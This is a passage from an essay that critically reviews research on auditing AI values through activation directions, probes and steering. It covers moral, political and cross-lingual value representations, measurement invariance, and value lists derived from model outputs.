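To test whether moral information causes the errors, Cho and colleagues changed the activations while the models rated grammar and price. With a moral direction d of length 1, they replaced each activation x with

x′ = x − α(d · x)d

An α of 1 removes the moral component, and an α of 2 reverses it, so that a kind act looks cruel along that direction. Removal didn't reliably change even the moral ratings, so the researchers used reversal.

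In Qwen2.5-7B, reversal at the best layer raised the correlation between economic ratings and price from 0.20 to 0.55. Intervening in the middle layers also improved grammar ratings, and two other models showed similar patterns. Ratings of unrelated qualities such as animal size didn't change.

It is odd that reversing the moral information should help. Suppose that a grammar rating equals g + βm, where g is the true grammatical quality, m is the morality of the act and β is the strength of the confusion. If all the moral information passed through the direction d, reversal would give g − βm, which is exactly as far from the truth. But if only a fraction φ of it passes through d, the result is

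g + β(1 − 2φ)m

and the confusion disappears when φ is one half. The improvement is thus good evidence that moral information interferes with the other ratings. It also suggests that the reversed component cancels moral information that reaches the rating by other routes, which would explain why plain removal did so little. As a repair this is fragile, because it depends on how much of the information happens to pass through one direction. It also made the moral ratings worse, and Cho and colleagues don't recommend it for that reason.

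The confusion may begin with the word "good", which people apply to deeds, sentences and objects. Base models also have overlapping directions for these different meanings, so some of the overlap must arise before instruction tuning. Tuning can still change it greatly. At one layer of Mistral Small 24B, the correlations between the moral and grammatical directions in the base and tuned versions differ by 1.07, which is possible only if one is positive and the other negative. No experiment has isolated the word's effect. That would require a comparison with a language that uses different words for "good" when describing deeds and sentences, which would introduce translation problems.

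### "Left", "right" and two kinds of freedom

Political labels combine several meanings more systematically. Journalists usually called France's National Front far right, but it supported economic policies closer to the left. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues divided the left–right axis into four: equality against the market, global cooperation against the nation, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They used paired statements about the same topics to compute directions for each axis in eight open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

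In a two-dimensional plot of activations from Llama-3-8B, pro-market statements, which the scheme places on the political right, mix with statements for civil liberty, which it places on the left. Hu and colleagues treat this as a confusion of left and right. It could also reflect a real similarity, since both kinds of statement favour less government control and could naturally use the word "freedom". The plot can't show which explanation is correct because it omits most of the dimensions in which the two groups might differ.

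Some of the confusion between concepts depends on the layer examined. With one method, the directions for a left-leaning and a right-leaning concept had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. This particular change comes from the model's own processing and the choice of layer. It can't come from the four-part scheme that Hu and colleagues credit with untangling the concepts, because they used the same scheme at both layers.

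A test on new material provides better evidence for the scheme. A single left–right probe did reasonably well on statements like those it was trained on, but its accuracy fell on statements from political questionnaires, while the separate probes remained accurate. An ambiguous label can work as long as the mixture of topics stays the same, but it becomes unreliable when the auditor applies the direction to texts with a different mixture, such as one with more economics.

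### From the abstract word to a concrete event

If sentences and scenarios are safer than words, an auditor might hope to learn a direction from abstract discussion of a value and apply it to real situations. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BACH-V* with six open models and ten concepts, including equality, courage, curiosity and rest.

For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences that had to contain the concept word and discuss the idea, plus 400 unrelated sentences. A language model then wrote a short interpretation of each sentence, and GPT-4o scored every word of these interpretations for relevance to the concept. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the scores from activations, then applied the probes to stories about concrete events and to the models' reasoning about choices.

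In all six models, the matching probe gave higher readings on average than the other nine, including on the concrete texts, which is evidence of transfer. Detecting abstract discussion in general can't explain why the matching probe's reading was highest, because it would have raised all ten readings together. A probe could have learned to do this because one of the unrelated sentences describes a concrete scene, children playing by a pond.

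Some published examples suggest that the word still matters. One story describes a failing power grid as "a system under stress, not a system at rest". Without steering, Qwen3-8B answered that the story was related to the human value of rest. In another, a scientist persists out of ego, "not by courage". The model at first answered that this had nothing to do with courage. After the researchers steered it towards courage, it changed its answer and cited the word's appearance in the text. Comparing stories that contain the value word with stories that don't would show how much of the transfer depends on the word.

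Steering changed the models' judgements about events and their choices between actions, but not their judgements about abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation may be that the abstract texts were easier to judge. The models were already almost certain about them, and the researchers had excluded such clear cases from the concrete texts. Steering that raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.73 would raise one of 0.99 only to 0.996.

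### What sentences bring in

A single word is enough when nearly all its uses carry the intended sense, as with "benevolence", or when the auditor only wants a rough first look. Sentences are better when the intended sense is one of the word's less common ones, as with "power", or when several words on the list share some other meaning. Scenarios are better still if the audit is meant to predict how a model will treat particular situations, because they don't need to mention the value.

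Every added word also brings in other content. In the study by Cho and colleagues, the published examples of harmful acts all involve technology, including a nuclear device, a swarm of nanobots and a faked video of a world leader. The virtuous acts show personal bravery or patience, such as hiding a child from soldiers. The moral direction may therefore partly reflect science-fiction themes, as well as the difference between pleasant and terrible events. If morality and pleasantness contribute perpendicular parts of equal length, the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and the auditor could name it after either.

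Cho and colleagues wrote more test sentences, in pairs matched for pleasantness. In one, a stallholder has a miserable morning but runs after a customer to return an overpayment. In the other, the stall sells out by noon and the owner keeps the overpayment. Claude Opus 4.8 rated both 5.0 for overall pleasantness, but rated the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8. The researchers conclude that pleasantness doesn't explain the link between morality and price, although this conclusion relies on one language model's ratings of both pleasantness and morality.

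If an auditor computed a moral direction from pairs that contrast honesty after a bad morning with dishonesty after a good one, the direction could also reflect unpleasantness, because every honest act would follow bad luck. The auditor can avoid this by including honest and dishonest acts after both good and bad mornings, so that pleasantness cancels out of the difference of means. Each further feature doubles the number of combinations, so balancing nine features besides the value itself would take 1,024. In practice, the auditor has to choose a few features to balance, and the rest can still become part of the direction.

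## Translated lists and the values of other cultures

Translating a list of value words raises three questions: whether each word keeps its meaning, whether the model uses the same direction for it in both languages, and whether the list contains the values that matter to people who speak the other language. Most research on activations has tested only whether the directions match. Even if a model used the same direction for "fairness" in English and Swahili, the list could still lack a value that most Swahili speakers would have included.

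### Seven concepts in 16 languages

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested seven concepts: commonsense morality, deontology (doing one's duty), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They used three families of models that are now old: LLaMA2-chat, Qwen-chat and BLOOMZ. They computed a direction for each concept in each language, from English examples and their machine translations, and compared the directions. For English and French, the average cosines were:

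| Model | Different values, both in English | Different values, English and French | Same value, English and French |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat-7B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Different values already have a cosine of about 0.5, probably because contrasts with opposites leave a shared component of good against bad. To see whether the two languages have more in common than this, split each direction of length 1 into a shared part g and an individual part u, and suppose that the individual parts of different values are unrelated. For LLaMA2-chat, the squared length of g is then 0.56, which leaves 0.44 for u. Between languages, the shared parts contribute 0.54 to the cosine of 0.95, so the individual parts contribute 0.41. If they are as long in French as in English, their own cosine is

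0.41 / 0.44 ≈ 0.93

The same calculation gives 0.94 for Qwen-chat and 0.82 for BLOOMZ, so the agreement between English and French reflects more than a shared sense of good and bad.

The similarity between the two directions may still depend heavily on the examples, because both directions are computed from the same sentences. One pair for utilitarianism contrasts getting free milkshakes at a malt shop with buying a giant cream cheese shake. Any peculiarity of such pairs remains after translation and makes the directions more alike. A stricter test would compute the French direction from examples that French speakers wrote independently.

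Xu and colleagues also tested whether a direction from one language transfers to another, meaning that it separates positive from negative texts in the second language at least as well as that language's own direction. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, transfer mostly ran from English to other languages. In one comparison, none of the directions from the seven other languages matched the English direction on English text, while six of seven matched the Indonesian direction on Indonesian text. In BLOOMZ-7B1, all seven matched the English direction on English text.

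The difference between the models follows their training data. English made up 90% of LLaMA2's data, no other language in the study exceeded 0.16%, and the English directions differed from those of the other languages. In BLOOMZ, whose data was only 30% English, the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, which had the least data. Tamil and Telugu, which are related, had similar directions, as did Swahili and Chichewa. An auditor who found a low cosine between English and Chichewa would therefore learn more about the training data than about the values of people in Malawi.

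High accuracy in a rare language can mislead too. LLaMA2-chat-7B's harmfulness direction correctly distinguished the harmless text from the harmful one in 94% of Chichewa pairs, although the listed training data contains no Chichewa. The directions for commonsense morality and utilitarianism scored 58% and 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model transfers what it learned in other languages. Another possibility is that the 94% reflects differences in format between the harmful and harmless requests. One harmless request asks for an answer "in 3 bullet points", and a difference like that can remain after translation into a language the model can barely process.

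Xu and colleagues left cultural differences in the meaning of values to future research, but these differences affect their fairness examples. In one pair, the positive text has a mother doing yardwork outside and the negative text has her cooking in the kitchen. Where women do most of the outdoor work, even an accurate translation of this pair no longer contrasts a stereotype with its opposite.

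### What survives translation

Researchers can more easily test whether the meaning of a text survives translation. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 51,744 Reddit and Twitter posts from English into Polish. People had already labelled the English posts for the moral foundations other than liberty. Skórski compared the posts using a program that gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. The average cosine between original and translation was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. A second measure, which compares the pattern of similarities among all the English posts with the pattern among the Polish ones, was 0.86 out of 1.

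Skórski then trained simple classifiers to recognise each foundation, once from the English posts and once from the Polish ones. The median gap between English and Polish was 0.018 across 50 combinations of foundation and topic, measured on the ranking score that Che and Wu also used, where guessing gives 0.5. Authority had the largest gap overall. Its score fell from 0.801 to 0.785 on Reddit and from 0.837 to 0.818 on Twitter.

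This is encouraging for an auditor who has to translate example sentences. But it covers only one language pair and one translator, and a few changes in tone could matter for moral content. In one post, for example, "sleeping with her" became a much cruder Polish phrase.

The test also can't detect cultural differences, because the Polish posts keep the English annotators' labels. It measures how well a classifier can recover an English reader's judgement from a Polish text. No Polish speaker wrote or labelled these posts, so the gap for authority has to come from the translation or from how the program represents Polish. Skórski instead attributes it to a real difference in how Polish people express authority. As Skórski suggests, Polish annotators could label a sample to find out whether they see authority in the same posts.

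### An English dictionary and a Chinese one

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, avoided translation by starting from separate English and Chinese dictionaries of moral words. Psychologists had built the Chinese dictionary separately to include concepts such as filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents. Gemini 3 Pro used the words to write pairs of sentences that began the same way, with one ending virtuously and the other wickedly. This produced 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese samples.

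The researchers trained linear probes on Llama 3.1's activations in English or Chinese and tested them in the other language, with separate probes for the virtue and the vice of each foundation. Some transferred much better in one direction. For care, Chinese probes were about 28 percentage points more accurate on English text than English probes were on Chinese text. For the virtue of sanctity, English probes had a similar advantage. Only the vice of sanctity, with words such as "defiled", transferred well both ways.

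Hu and colleagues conclude that the two languages have "shared yet different" moral subspaces. They attribute the asymmetry to how broad each concept is. In their view, the Chinese concept of care includes the Confucian ideal of *ren*, or benevolence, so a Chinese probe also detects the narrower English concept.

The asymmetry could also have a simpler source. Write a(E, C) for the accuracy of an English probe on Chinese text, and L(E, C) for how far that falls short of a Chinese probe's accuracy on the same text. The gap that Hu and colleagues measure is then

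a(E, C) − a(C, E) = [a(C, C) − a(E, E)] + [L(C, E) − L(E, C)]

The first bracket is the difference in how easily each language's probes recognise the concept in their own language, which doesn't depend on transfer. If the English sentences about care are easier to classify, the gap will be negative even if transfer weakens both probes equally. When one probe had to tell all ten categories apart, its best accuracy was 66% in English and about 63% in Chinese, so difficulty was similar overall, but it could still differ for a particular foundation.

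The dictionaries also differ. The Chinese one lists a phrase for incorruptibility under loyalty, whereas an English list would put it under fairness. It lists public protest as a vice against authority, though Hu and colleagues note that English speakers would often connect protest with rights. The probes for loyalty as a virtue and for vices against authority are among those that transferred poorly in both directions between the languages. A model that represented incorruptibility and protest identically in both languages would still produce this result, because the Chinese and English probes learned from different concepts.

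An auditor could separate the effect of the word list from the effect of the language by translating each dictionary's sentences into the other language. This gives four sets of examples, with the English and Chinese lists each in both languages. If probes fail to transfer between lists within one language, the lists account for the difference. The model or the translation is responsible if probes fail to transfer between languages on the same list.

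### Directions that work in both languages

Steering gives stronger evidence that languages share directions. Han and colleagues computed directions from English conversations, and steering with them also changed models' answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. The effects were strongest in the middle layers, where Xu and colleagues had found the greatest similarity between languages.

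*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, started from the 12 "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party has promoted since 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. A language model wrote dilemmas in Chinese on topics from the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, and students removed poor ones. After translation into five languages, the collection had 86,400 dilemmas. Directions computed from the Chinese versions also steered models in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

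Schwartz's values transfer from English to Chinese, and the party's from Chinese to English. This mostly shows that a multilingual model processes translations of the same text in similar ways. It doesn't show that a list suits the speakers of the second language, because by that test both lists would suit both groups.

In all 12 sets of Chinese dilemmas, the option that goes against the value puts short-term or personal gain first. The directions could therefore share a component for resisting selfishness. That component alone might explain the transfer between languages, because it could raise support for patriotism, integrity and the other values in any language. Steering with one value's direction and measuring support for the other 11 would show how much of the effect is specific to that value.

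Even for a list of values that suits everyone, English may not be the best source of directions. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that directions for positive and negative sentiment worked better in lower-resource languages when they came from word lists in several languages than when they came from English alone. The advantage was clearest in the model Gemma 3.

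### Two kinds of authority

The Chinese word *zhōng* means devotion to a ruler, a country or an institution. It combines loyalty with respect for authority, so it doesn't match any single moral foundation. The dictionary that Hu and colleagues used lists words built on *zhōng* under loyalty, and filial piety, or *xiào*, under authority. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) treats both as kinds of authority.

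Li and colleagues divided authority into a family kind and an institutional kind because of a problem in their data. They had 847 English dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese test. Language models scored each dilemma for the six foundations in the revised questionnaire of Atari and colleagues (2023). The authority scores varied unexpectedly between the collections, because most of the English dilemmas were about families and most of the Chinese ones were about institutions. Dividing authority made the models' verdicts easier to predict.

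An auditor who kept a single entry for authority could mistake this difference in topics for a difference in language. Suppose that a model has two unrelated directions of length 1, f for authority in the family and g for authority in institutions, and that both are identical in English and Chinese. If 80% of the English examples concern families and 80% of the Chinese ones institutions, the two directions for authority are 0.8f + 0.2g and 0.2f + 0.8g. Their cosine is

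(0.16 + 0.16) / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.47

The auditor would report that the model understands authority quite differently in the two languages, although it has the same two concepts in both.

Back-translation, a common check on translations, would not reveal the problem. One translator puts the list into the second language and another translates it back. "Loyalty" can become a word built on *zhōng* and return as "loyalty", so the entry passes. The check shows that each word is a usual translation of the other, but not what else either word covers.

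### Measurement invariance

Psychologists look for such problems in questionnaires with tests of measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The usual model for a person's answer to item i is

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the person's level of the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects it, τᵢ is the answer expected when η is zero, and εᵢ is random error.

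Researchers test three increasingly strict conditions. Configural invariance requires the same items to reflect the same traits in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings (λᵢ), which lets researchers compare how a trait relates to other variables across groups. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts (τᵢ), without which comparing the groups' average scores can be meaningless.

A measure of authority could fail at either end of this scale. In one country, people who defer to their parents may also defer to officials, so a single trait explains both sets of answers. If the two vary independently elsewhere, configural invariance fails, and an overall score for authority mixes two traits. Or the items may reflect one trait everywhere, but people in one country rate an item about obeying parents two points higher because they consider it good manners. Their total across the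 six authority items then rises by two points, although nobody there respects authority more.

The same caution applies to comparing people with models. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six models a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that researchers had validated with people. Among 1,282 Norwegians, care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between these two groups of foundations were only 0.08 to 0.37.

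Three of the six models failed an attention check. Qwen3-14B, which passed, scored 26.7 for purity on a scale from 6 to 36, compared with a human average of 20.0. We can't conclude that it values purity more than Norwegians do, because the items may not reflect the same trait in a model. The study couldn't test this, because invariance tests use the way answers vary together across many people, and each model gave only one set of answers, with every question in a separate conversation.

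Audits of activations need something like scalar invariance too. Suppose a model's activations for Chinese text differ from those for English by a constant offset d. The reading of a text along a value direction v, such as loyalty, then changes by v · d, so every Chinese text may seem more loyal than its English translation. The offset cancels in a difference of means within one language. But a probe applies a threshold learned in one language to activations from the other, so an offset could have lowered the transfer that Hu and colleagues measured. An auditor can remove the offset by subtracting each language's average activation on neutral text, assuming that neutral texts in both languages express equally little of the value.

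### Different judgements from similar reasoning

Shared directions don't guarantee that a model will judge the same case alike in every language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of their four collections of moral questions began in English and one in Chinese. For the fourth, speakers of each language had given their own judgements, so no translation was involved. On this native collection, the models' agreement with people was highest in English and lowest in Hindi:

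| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The models did best in Russian, even on the questions from China. The low score for Hindi might be due to the models' weaker understanding of Hindi or to greater disagreement among the Hindi speakers, but translation can't explain it.

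The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a language model score explanations by Qwen3.5-27B for ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, scored highest in every language except Hindi, where duty scored highest. They conclude that changing the language changes a model's judgements but does not make its moral abstractions local. They also traced explanations by another model, OLMo-2-32B, to matching passages in its training data. The matches were mostly in the language of the answer, but only about 3% of the words in its English explanations were copied from them.

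This conclusion depends partly on the vocabulary. A fixed list of ten frameworks can show that an explanation moves from consequences to duty, but an explanation based on a concept outside the list still has to be assigned to one of the ten. Farid and colleagues also measured moral language in the explanations, using an English dictionary of moral foundations that they translated into the other five languages. If Hindi explanations use moral words with no English counterpart, the dictionary would understate their moral content, and Hindi did have the lowest scores.

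Their comparison with native human values doesn't rely on that dictionary. They tested whether the values of people who had judged a dilemma predicted the model's choice. Four of the 30 combinations of language and moral foundation gave statistically significant results: fairness in English and Spanish, with opposite signs, and authority and sanctity in Russian. Chance alone would produce 1.5 such results on average, and four or more about 6% of the time if the tests were independent. These results give little sign that the models follow each community's values, at least as far as the moral foundations describe them.

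An audit could also miss differences between languages by reading activations at the wrong time. Li and colleagues separately varied the language of a dilemma and the language of the model's written reasoning. Across nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of harsh verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the dilemma's language. An auditor who reads activations only while the model processes the dilemma would miss the larger effect.

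### Universal lists and native lists

The best argument for a universal list is that it allows comparison. If an auditor measures ten values in Arabic and ten different ones in Spanish, they have no matching directions to compare and can't tell whether the model treats the two languages alike. Schwartz's list also has unusually wide support from studies of people, as psychologists have tested its structure in more than 80 countries. That makes it a reasonable starting point for an audit in a language with no value list of its own. However, those studies asked people about the values in Schwartz's theory, so they can show that these values form a similar pattern in many places but not whether the list leaves out anything important.

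A native list can include values that a universal one leaves out. *Same Values, Different Languages?* compared its list with Schwartz's and found that Schwartz's has no direct counterpart for prosperity, meaning the nation's economic and military strength. A person can want a strong country without wanting personal power or safety, so neither of Schwartz's nearest entries is a good substitute.

But somebody has to decide which values are native. A list from the Chinese government and its newspaper shows what the government wants citizens to value, and a list from surveys or family letters might be quite different. Auditors also have to choose a culture as well as a language. People speak Spanish in Madrid, Lima and Los Angeles, so prompting a model in Spanish doesn't specify which of these groups to compare it with.

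The Chinese lists also depend partly on existing theories. The Chinese moral dictionary uses the same five foundations as the English one, so it can change which words fall under authority but can't add a sixth foundation. The 12-value list doesn't specify which values conflict, and the researchers took most of the conflicts in their dilemmas from Schwartz's theory. Lexicons compiled from text in the language itself could avoid these preset categories.

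### A value that isn't on the list

Comparing translated lists can't reveal a value that the English list lacks, however well the directions agree. Comparing six moral foundations in English with their Chinese translations gives six cosines, one for each foundation. Even if all six equal 1, the model could also have a separate direction for *xiào* that affects its advice to Chinese users. No example on either list was written to express *xiào*, so the six cosines would be the same if the model had no such direction. Adding 20 more languages would add 120 cosines but still wouldn't reveal it.

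To find the missing value, somebody who knows it has to write examples of it. The auditor can then ask how much of its direction the list already covers. If the list's directions w₁ to w₆ have length 1 and stand at right angles, and u is the direction for *xiào*, also of length 1, the share of u's squared length that lies outside the list is

1 − Σ (u · wᵢ)²

With cosines of 0.4 for authority, 0.4 for care, 0.3 for loyalty and 0 for the rest, the share outside the list's directions is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09), or 0.59. If the list's directions overlap, the auditor first has to replace them with perpendicular ones that span the same space, so that the overlap isn't counted twice.

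Even if a large share of the model's representation of *xiào* lies outside the list, that doesn't establish a separate value. The examples of *xiào* all involve parents and children, a topic that also lies largely outside the six foundations, so the topic could account for the share. To check, the auditor would need Chinese speakers to write contrasting examples about the same families, in which an adult child is kind or obedient for a reason other than *xiào*. If the part outside the list could still be used to identify *xiào* in new examples, and adding it to the model's activations changed the model's advice about ageing parents, the English list would be missing something that the model uses.

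## Lists built from the models' own words

An audit can leave out a value like *xiào* because nobody who wrote the word list had heard of it. Auditors can reduce that risk by collecting value words from existing text and using statistics to group them. Most attempts to do this for language models start from what the models write, not from their activations. Auditors who study activations can still use the resulting lists to choose which concepts to find directions for.

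### Values that have a word

The idea comes from the lexical hypothesis in psychology, which holds that languages develop words for the differences between people that matter socially, so a dictionary should contain a word for nearly every important value. Psychologists collect value words from dictionaries and thesauruses, remove synonyms and obscure terms, and ask people to rate the rest, for example by how important each value is to them. Factor analysis then groups words whose ratings rise and fall together. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of Estonian and Romanian values that used this method, and a comparison of lists from the Netherlands, Austria and Spain.

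Schwartz started with a theory and then collected data, whereas a lexical study starts with the data. It doesn't fix the number of groups beforehand, and the groups can differ between languages. But a language's vocabulary can bias the results. A language with 30 words for kindness and three for courage will tend to produce a larger kindness factor, even if its speakers care about both equally. Dictionaries also tend to miss values that take a phrase to express, such as work-life balance.

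### From model text to five factors

Ye and colleagues replaced the dictionary with text written by language models. They took model responses from four earlier collections and used one model to break them into short statements that reveal a value. Kaleido, a model trained to name the values behind a statement, supplied most of the labels. This produced 127,407 labels, of which 1,183 were distinct. When two labels had nearly the same meaning, they kept the more frequent one, which left 123 labels.

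To find out which values go together, they needed many subjects with different values. They combined 33 models with 21 system prompts, giving 693 subjects, and asked each subject 123 questions, one written for each value. Another model, ValueLlama, scored how far the answers supported or opposed each value. Principal component analysis grouped the values whose scores varied together. After dropping values that didn't fit clearly, the researchers had 92 values in five factors:

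| Factor | Number of values | Strongest examples | Cronbach's alpha | Average correlation implied by alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Rule-following | 15 | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Self-competence | 6 | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 | 0.35 |
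| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, evidence-based, logic | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the values in a factor vary together. If the k values in a factor have an average correlation of r with one another, and all vary equally, it is

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

so it rises with the number of values as well as with their similarity. The last column solves this for r. The four rationality values are actually more closely related than the 43 values under social responsibility, whose high alpha comes from their number. That number depends on the merging. Equity, equality, justice and "unbiased" all survived as separate entries, and a stricter filter would have made the factor smaller.

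The original 1,183 labels were also influenced by earlier lists. Some of the responses answered questions adapted from 44 human psychological inventories. At least 745 of the labels came up in a collection made by asking models directly to list their values, a method that Ye and colleagues themselves criticise as incomplete and prone to socially desirable answers.

Schwartz's list had a larger influence through the system prompts. Of the 21 prompts, 19 told the model to answer as an assistant that desires one of his refined values, such as "having an exciting life" for stimulation, so about 90% of the subjects had an assigned Schwartz value. Models told to want excitement will favour adventure over stability, and models told to want safety will do the reverse. This difference is enough to produce a risk-taking factor. The researchers could check whether the prompts caused the factor by subtracting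 each prompt's average scores across the 33 models before looking for factors. Any grouping that remained would come from differences between the models.

The scoring model, ValueLlama, may also create correlations between values. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*. It learned from the items of human inventories and from values labelled by other language models. They suggest that its results match theory well partly because it has learned how values correlate and uses this when scoring. If ValueLlama tends to find equality in every answer where it finds equity, the two values will end up in the same factor whatever the tested models are like.

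### Does the new list fit better than Schwartz's?

Ye and colleagues compared their five factors with Schwartz's ten values and with the four broader groups those values form. They measured how well each system explained the pattern of scores, and how well it predicted which of two models would do better on a safety benchmark:

| Value system | Comparative fit index (higher is better) | Approximation error (lower is better) | Correct safety predictions |
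|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's four groups | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% |
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% |

The five factors did best on the first measure and worst on the second. Psychologists usually look for a comparative fit index of at least 0.9, so none of the three fits well. The comparison also favours the new system. Ye and colleagues assigned each model-derived value to the Schwartz value with the most similar text embedding, even for entries like timeliness and accessibility, which his theory doesn't cover. The five factors were derived from these same entries, and the separate half of the data used to test them came from the same pool of models and prompts. A fairer comparison would also test how well the five factors organise the items of Schwartz's questionnaire.

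The advantage in predicting safety is uncertain too, because the reported spread in accuracy was 9 to 16 percentage points. Schwartz's four groups also did better than the ten values they are built from, which suggests that short lists had an advantage, probably because the classifier had few models to learn from.

In a third test, the researchers trained a model towards target values taken from human preferences. Harmlessness scored −1.26 with the five factors and −1.40 with Schwartz's ten values, while helpfulness was almost the same. An earlier version of the method, also based on Schwartz's values, had scored −1.52 for harmlessness. Changing the scoring model and training set-up therefore improved harmlessness almost as much as changing the list did.

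Ye and colleagues also argue that their 123 values cover real conversations better than Schwartz's ten. Each of 512 conversations contained at least six of the 123, while Schwartz's values covered only 93% of conversations. But a list with 12 times as many entries will almost always cover more. The average conversation received 47.6 of the 123 labels, which suggests that the scoring model applies them generously.

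Rationality stands out because none of Schwartz's ten values correlates with it above 0.47, while each of the other four factors has a correlation of at least 0.62 in absolute value with one of the ten. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a difference between models and people, but they didn't measure any people. Rationality might have had a close counterpart in the 20-value version of Schwartz's list that Abootorabi and colleagues used, which includes objectivity.

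### The same models under four theories

A more direct way to see how much a list matters is to measure the same models with several lists. Ye, Xie and colleagues did this with 17 models, all now old. They used Schwartz's ten values, Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, the Life Values Inventory, and a scale for the need for cognitive closure, which is a preference for order and clear answers. Four pairs of entries from different theories should have nearly the same meaning, so models that score high on one should score high on the other. The correlations across the 17 models were:

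| Pair | Questionnaires | Questionnaire items rephrased as requests for advice | Free answers scored by ValueLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance and discomfort with ambiguity | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| Individualism and self-direction | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.61 |
| Indulgence and hedonism | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| Concern for others and benevolence | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

The free answers agreed best, with an average correlation of 0.57. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that two randomly chosen models come in the same order on both entries is

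1/2 + arcsin(0.57)/π ≈ 0.69

Switching theories would therefore reverse the order of nearly a third of model pairs, even on entries meant to measure the same thing. ValueLlama has learned how values correlate, which may have inflated the apparent agreement.

The theories account for only part of the disagreement. GPT-4o wrote five separate questions for each value, so the answers being scored also differed from one theory to the next. According to the extended 2024 version of *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, one question for loyalty to family or group was about defending a close friend at work, which is a loose match. Scoring the same answers under all four theories would separate the effect of the theory from the effect of the questions. With only 17 models, each correlation is also imprecise.

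The choice of theory also affected which values seemed relevant to safety. Hofstede's dimensions predicted safety scores better than Schwartz's values. Long-term orientation raised the predicted score, and masculinity (Hofstede's term for a culture's emphasis on competition and success) lowered it. An auditor who used only Schwartz's ten values would have no entry for long-term orientation.

None of the 17 models supported conformity overall. The models may reject it, or the scoring model, ValueLlama, may tend to classify statements as opposing it. When Ye, Xie and colleagues scored 791 blogs written by people, conformity also had a negative average, the only one of Schwartz's ten values to do so. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of scoring model can greatly affect the results. When several language models rated the same texts for Schwartz's values, the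 ratings changed sign between models 48% of the time. Asking the models to rank texts against one another reduced this to 29%.

### Thousands of values from Claude's conversations

In 2025, Anthropic built a much longer list by cataloguing 3,307 values in Claude's replies across 700,000 anonymised conversations with users. For a July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, its researchers grouped these by hand into 339. Claude then marked each as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, drawn in roughly equal numbers from three Claude models and 20 languages. The researchers looked for values that tend to appear together, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

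The four main axes are deference against caution, warmth against rigor, depth against brevity, and candor against execution. Together they capture 15% of the variation. Four axes would capture only about 1.2% if the 339 values were unrelated and equally variable, so there is real structure, but these axes leave most of the variation unexplained.

The differences between models were small. Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If positions follow a normal distribution, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet one about 61% of the time. Their directions matched what users and Anthropic staff had said about the models, which is some evidence that the labels reflect real behaviour.

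Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. Polite language was one of the signs of warmth, and languages differ in how much politeness they normally require. Part of this result may therefore reflect ordinary manners in Hindi and Arabic rather than a different balance of values.

Naming the axes is also a choice. Accommodation and respect for preferences are among the strongest values on both the "deference" end of one axis and the "brevity" end of another, where compliance is also strong. Somebody else could have called the second axis "depth against obedience", and readers would have drawn a different conclusion from the same numbers.

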